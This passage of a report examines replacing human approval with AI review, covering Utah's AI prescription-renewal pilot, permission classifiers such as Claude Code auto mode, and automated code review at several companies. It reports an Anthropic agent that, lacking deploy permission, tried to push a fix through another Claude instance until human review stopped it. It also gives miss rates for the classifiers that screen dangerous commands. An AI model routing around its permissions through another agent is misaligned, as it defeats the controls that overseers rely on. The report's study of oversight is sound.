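| AI recommended renewal | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| AI referred the request | 87 | 193 | 280 |
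| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the AI missed about 10% of the requests that needed a physician. If the first physician's judgment counts instead, it missed about 25%, though a physician might want more information about a renewal that wasn't dangerous. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small.

Later data are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures journalists obtained from the state, covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2% of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's results for the state.

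About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians up to then as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. State slides titled *Healthcare AI* list later changes, including stronger health-record requirements and clearer liability terms.

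### Who is liable for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and requires the company to cover claims against the state agencies involved. But the state's licensing division won't discipline Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. It also won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a physician who made no decision about it.

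In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello points out that courts haven't yet had to decide whether Doctronic has the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. But according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers found that the company's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration, which could make it hard to sue.

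### The case for the pilot and the objections

Supporters argue that patients stop taking medicines partly because renewals are slow. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Patients pay $4 for a renewal and can get one at any hour. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI can safely cut costs and widen access in low-risk care. The state doesn't yet have robust evidence of these benefits.

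Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be more thorough than the review they replace. The comparison is reasonable, but physicians' agreement with the AI can't settle it. The state would need to follow patients whose prescriptions were renewed in each way and compare their outcomes.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That review addressed the concern in phase one, but most renewals would not have it in phase three.

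The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The head of the American Medical Association told *Fortune* that medicine also depends on judgment, context and accountability. A more specific objection, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, is that some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, need blood tests to be used safely, and public documents don't show that the AI can see the results. If it can't, it has to rely on what the patient remembers and may miss cases it should refer.

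Utah is considering a stricter definition of human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation, published on 24 November, under which a licensed clinician must evaluate each output before it reaches the patient and be free to change or reject it. The definition would exclude checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, and letting the output go ahead unless the clinician objects. It would also exclude review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. By that definition, the pilot's second and third phases have no meaningful human review. They could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state, which couldn't waive malpractice liability.

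## What the cases share and how organisations decide

Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies how many renewals physicians must review before renewals no longer need their prior approval. Most of the companies in the other cases set such conditions for themselves. They generally let a model approve low-risk work that was easy to undo and had a person approve the rest. Few had measured how many errors their human reviewers caught, so most couldn't tell how much protection they were giving up.

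### The cases side by side

In the table, the human baseline is any measurement of how people did the same job.

| Case | What the model reviews | How independent the reviewer is | External feedback | Can errors be undone? | Human baseline | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory self-correction | Its own answers | Same model, same conversation | None | Nothing to undo | Rarely measured | Nobody |
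| OpenAI's code reviewer | Finished code changes | Separate review, same underlying model | Can run the code | Yes, before the merge | None on the same changes | The engineer who ships the code |
| Claude Code auto mode | Risky actions | Separate call to a Claude model that sees only part of the record | None | Often not | Testers caught 13.6% of planted commands, the model 89% | The user |
| Auto mode on AmPermBench | Actions that follow vague requests | Separate call to a Claude model | None | Test environment only | None | Nobody |
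| Codex Auto-review | Requests to leave the sandbox | Separate Codex agent that sees tool results | Can look up facts | Often not | None | The user |
| Meta's RADAR | Low-risk code changes | Separate model, plus a score trained on past incidents | Builds and tests | Usually | None on the same changes | The author's on-call team, for changes by people |
| Vercel | The risk of each pull request | Google's Gemini | None for the risk label | Usually | 2 reverts in 513 changes with human review, 0 in 671 without | Not specified |
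| Intercom | Small pull requests | Several separate agents | Tests, and monitoring after release | Usually | Revert rates by author, not by reviewer | The engineer who ships the code |
| Customer.io | Simpler pull requests | Separate model review | Tests count as evidence | Usually | Time to merge only | Not specified |
| Claude Code team | Pull requests | Several fresh instances of Claude | Tests, and use by employees | Usually, through an update | None | Anthropic's engineers |
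| Anthropic and Amazon incidents | No known model review | Not applicable | Not known | Partly | None | The company |
| Bashi AI | Colleagues' pull requests | Separate Claude Code session | A required test | Usually | None | The technical lead, on paper |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Requests to renew prescriptions | Unclear, though physicians approve every renewal at first | A prescription database | Not once the patient has taken the medicine | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Doctronic, though courts haven't tested this |

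The cases provide the least evidence on how well human reviewers perform. Only Anthropic's August study had people and a model judge the same dangerous items. Vercel's comparison is based on two reverts, and in Utah nobody measured how often the physicians were wrong.

### Common features and exceptions

The companies that merge code without human review mostly do so for changes they can revert. They keep human reviewers for areas such as payments, authentication and infrastructure, where a fault can do more damage. Several also name someone who remains responsible. At Intercom, this is the engineer who ships the change.

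Permission classifiers are an exception, because they approve some actions that nobody can undo. But both products leave certain decisions to the user. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to OpenAI, Codex's requests to operate an application on the user's computer still go straight to the user.

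Most of the pipelines also use tests, which help only if the pipeline reads the results correctly. On 1 October, a merge script at Bashi AI recorded four changes as passing their checks. Manji found that three had failed the required test, and that no test run for the fourth had started before the merge. The script had read a combined status for each pull request instead of the result of the required test.

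Companies may also overestimate how independent their reviewers are. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes a set of review agents, each with a narrow task, and argues that they don't share biases and blind spots. Separate tasks should help them notice different faults, but agents that run on the same model can still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

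### When a human review is worth its cost

Suppose a model already reviews every item, and a company is deciding whether a person should approve each one too. Let b be the base rate of bad items, d the extra share of bad items that the person catches, L the average loss from a bad item that gets through, and c the cost of one human review. The person prevents an average loss of b × d × L per item, so the company should keep the person if

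b × d × L > c.

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a review costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of somebody's time at $60 an hour. Both figures are illustrative. In Anthropic's August study, people caught six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, which adds 0.57 percentage points. Human review is then worth keeping only if the average loss is above $0.50 / (0.001 × 0.0057), or about $88,000.

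A better reviewer would be worth keeping at much lower stakes. If a reviewer caught half of the 11% of commands that auto mode missed, the share caught would rise by 5.5 percentage points and the threshold would fall to about $9,100.

The $88,000 figure is uncertain because it depends on only six commands. The testers' true contribution could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, which gives a threshold from about $240,000 down to $40,000. The threshold depends just as much on the base rate of dangerous actions, which companies rarely know. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, all these thresholds are ten times higher.

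The calculation also assumes that a person reviews every action. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the model misses 11 of them. Having a person review all 100,000 costs $50,000, and if the person catches half of the 11, that comes to about $9,100 for each dangerous action stopped. Suppose instead that the person reviews only 1,000 actions picked out by a risk score, and that these include four of the 11. Even if each review takes ten times as long and costs $5, and the person still catches only half, each dangerous action stopped costs $2,500. A good risk score can therefore make human review worthwhile for a small share of actions when reviewing all of them isn't.

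When organisations evaluate a review step, they should count the time that work spends waiting for review, which can matter more than the reviewer's own time. The model's review is usually cheap by comparison. Phamous and colleagues report that each risk assessment at Vercel costs about $0.054.

The loss L should include only the harm that remains after a company has noticed and repaired the fault. At Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. The company now tries to make each failure easier to contain instead of trying to keep the number of incidents flat. If it succeeds, L falls, and approval before the merge becomes less valuable.

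### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts a sign-off only as a way of finding errors, and doesn't account for who has the authority to approve an action. Sometimes only the user knows what a request covers, as with the request to cancel "the stale jobs". The company has to decide who may authorise an action before it works out whether that person's time is worth paying for.

Accountability is missing too. If the law requires a person to oversee a decision, a company can't drop that person because their review is expected to save little. A named owner can be useful even without catching errors, but a company can name one without holding work until that person approves it.

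Rare catastrophes make the average loss hard to estimate because a company may never have seen one. Suppose 99 of every 100 dangerous actions that get through cost $100 each, and the other costs $5 million. The average loss is about $50,000, well above the $9,100 threshold. But a company that had seen 50 such actions would have about a 60% chance of having seen only the $100 kind, and would then wrongly conclude that human sign-off wasn't worth keeping. Even a company that knew the true average might reasonably pay more than the rule implies if it couldn't survive a $5 million loss.

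A human reviewer's contribution is easy to overestimate because reviewers and models tend to miss the same problems. If the testers' misses in the August study had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have added about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.57, and the threshold would have been about $33,000 instead of $88,000. A company therefore has to measure what its reviewers catch among items the model has already passed.

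A model can also make many errors at once. If it misreads a rule, it may approve the same bad change hundreds of times in a day. The decision rule gives the same answer whether the resulting losses come all at once or over several years, but a company may find sudden losses much harder to survive.

### How companies remove a sign-off

Some companies start by recording what their human reviewers contribute. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes how Ona, which sells automated code review, spent two weeks tracking pull requests on which the reviewer did nothing except approve. It then let an agent approve changes of fewer than 1,000 lines, provided they didn't affect any of the following:

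- database migrations
- login or permission logic
- infrastructure or the configuration of automated checks
- audit logging or monitoring
- definitions of the data formats that services use to communicate

A person still merges every change. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, but Stark gives no revert or incident rate. A reviewer who adds nothing may have missed a bug, so Ona's method could have identified carelessly reviewed changes as well as safe ones. Checking which changes later caused trouble would help separate the two.

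A company can run a model alongside its human reviewers before the model's approval counts. Clinton explains that at Anthropic, people approve a new AI reviewer's comments until it has earned trust, and that the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

Organisations can also test automated reviews against past failures. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is an improvement, but the reviews would probably have missed the other two-thirds.

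Setting limits before the trial begins helps because nobody has results to explain away yet. Besides its limit on reverts, Vercel planned to stop if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week or if its engineers turned against the system. If the usual rollback rate had doubled from 2.8 to 5.6 a week, any one week would have had only about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit. A weekly limit will catch a sudden disaster quickly, but a company also needs to compare longer periods to notice a gradual decline.

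Companies usually give the model the work that is easiest to undo, and add more as its track record grows. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and still requires human approval throughout some codebases. It took a similar approach to security reviews of planned projects. Claude first assessed the designs for the security team. Once that team trusted the assessments, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding automatic approval, which gave them a chance to object before the company depended on it.

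People need to keep checking some of the work after a model starts approving it. Anthropic logs the reasoning behind every automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A small random sample will often miss bad approvals when they are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 will contain no bad ones about 74% of the time. A weighted sample should find more, but the company has to correct for the weighting to estimate its overall rate of bad approvals.

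A company also needs a way to restore human review when results get worse. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta can pause RADAR for any use that triggers a safety incident, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused one. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, restores review for individual engineers. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of its low-risk changes ship without human review (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that*). If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves. This gives engineers a good reason to ask for review, but it works only as fast as the company finds defects.

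A new model is another reason to return to an earlier stage. Ona treats replacing the model as a material change to its approval policy. In one case at Anthropic, the older model's record was a poor guide to what its replacement would do. Clinton describes an agent there that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes. After an upgrade, it tried to get around this limit by asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review stopped the fix.

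### Exceptions at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health

Engineers who let a model approve nearly everything may still make exceptions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes one engineer's exception at each of three companies:

| Engineer | Company | What the engineer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kai Zhou | Nuro, which develops self-driving technology | Reads each pull request review that Claude writes for him before it goes out |
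| Chad Kunsman | Gusto, which makes software for small businesses | Checks every tool call when Claude works on production infrastructure or live services |
| Evan Magnussen | Garner Health, a healthcare technology company | Doesn't let auto mode approve Slack messages, emails or other communication with people |

These are the engineers' own habits, which Vorwerck doesn't present as company policy. Anthropic published the account to promote auto mode, so it probably chose satisfied customers. That makes it more interesting that even these users don't leave everything to the classifier.

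Kunsman's exception closely fits the decision rule: he weighs the time he would save against how likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be". Zhou's and Magnussen's exceptions have less to do with finding errors. A clumsy email seldom costs $9,100, but it represents the person who sends it, and Magnussen says he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with other people.

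Kunsman may give up some protection when he switches modes, because his own check seems to replace the classifier's instead of adding to it. He probably reviews commands much better than the paid testers did, because he knows his systems and works in sessions of about 20 minutes, but keeping both checks would be safer.

Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, in Claude Code's settings. This simpler protection doesn't depend on a person or a model noticing the danger.

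### What engineers said in the LeadDev survey

Few organisations seem to have the information they need to apply the decision rule. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a report that Kerner covered in November 2026. CodeRabbit sponsored the report, and evidence that human reviewers are overloaded helps the company sell its product. The answers also describe what respondents believe about their organisations, which may differ from what happens there.

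According to Kerner, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. So many of these organisations must be using self-review in addition to human sign-off.

The human reviews may not be very thorough. 58% of respondents said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do. A company that assumed these reviewers caught most of the errors the model missed would probably overestimate d.

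Estimates of the base rate and the loss would be no better. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens (the units of text that models process) they use. About a quarter track no measures of code review. Just 14% have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently.

The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer Kerner reports was the person who requested the change (48%). Another 14% chose the person who approved it, although there may be no such person in that scenario. A company that removes human approval should name an owner for each change beforehand, because its engineers may disagree about who is accountable.
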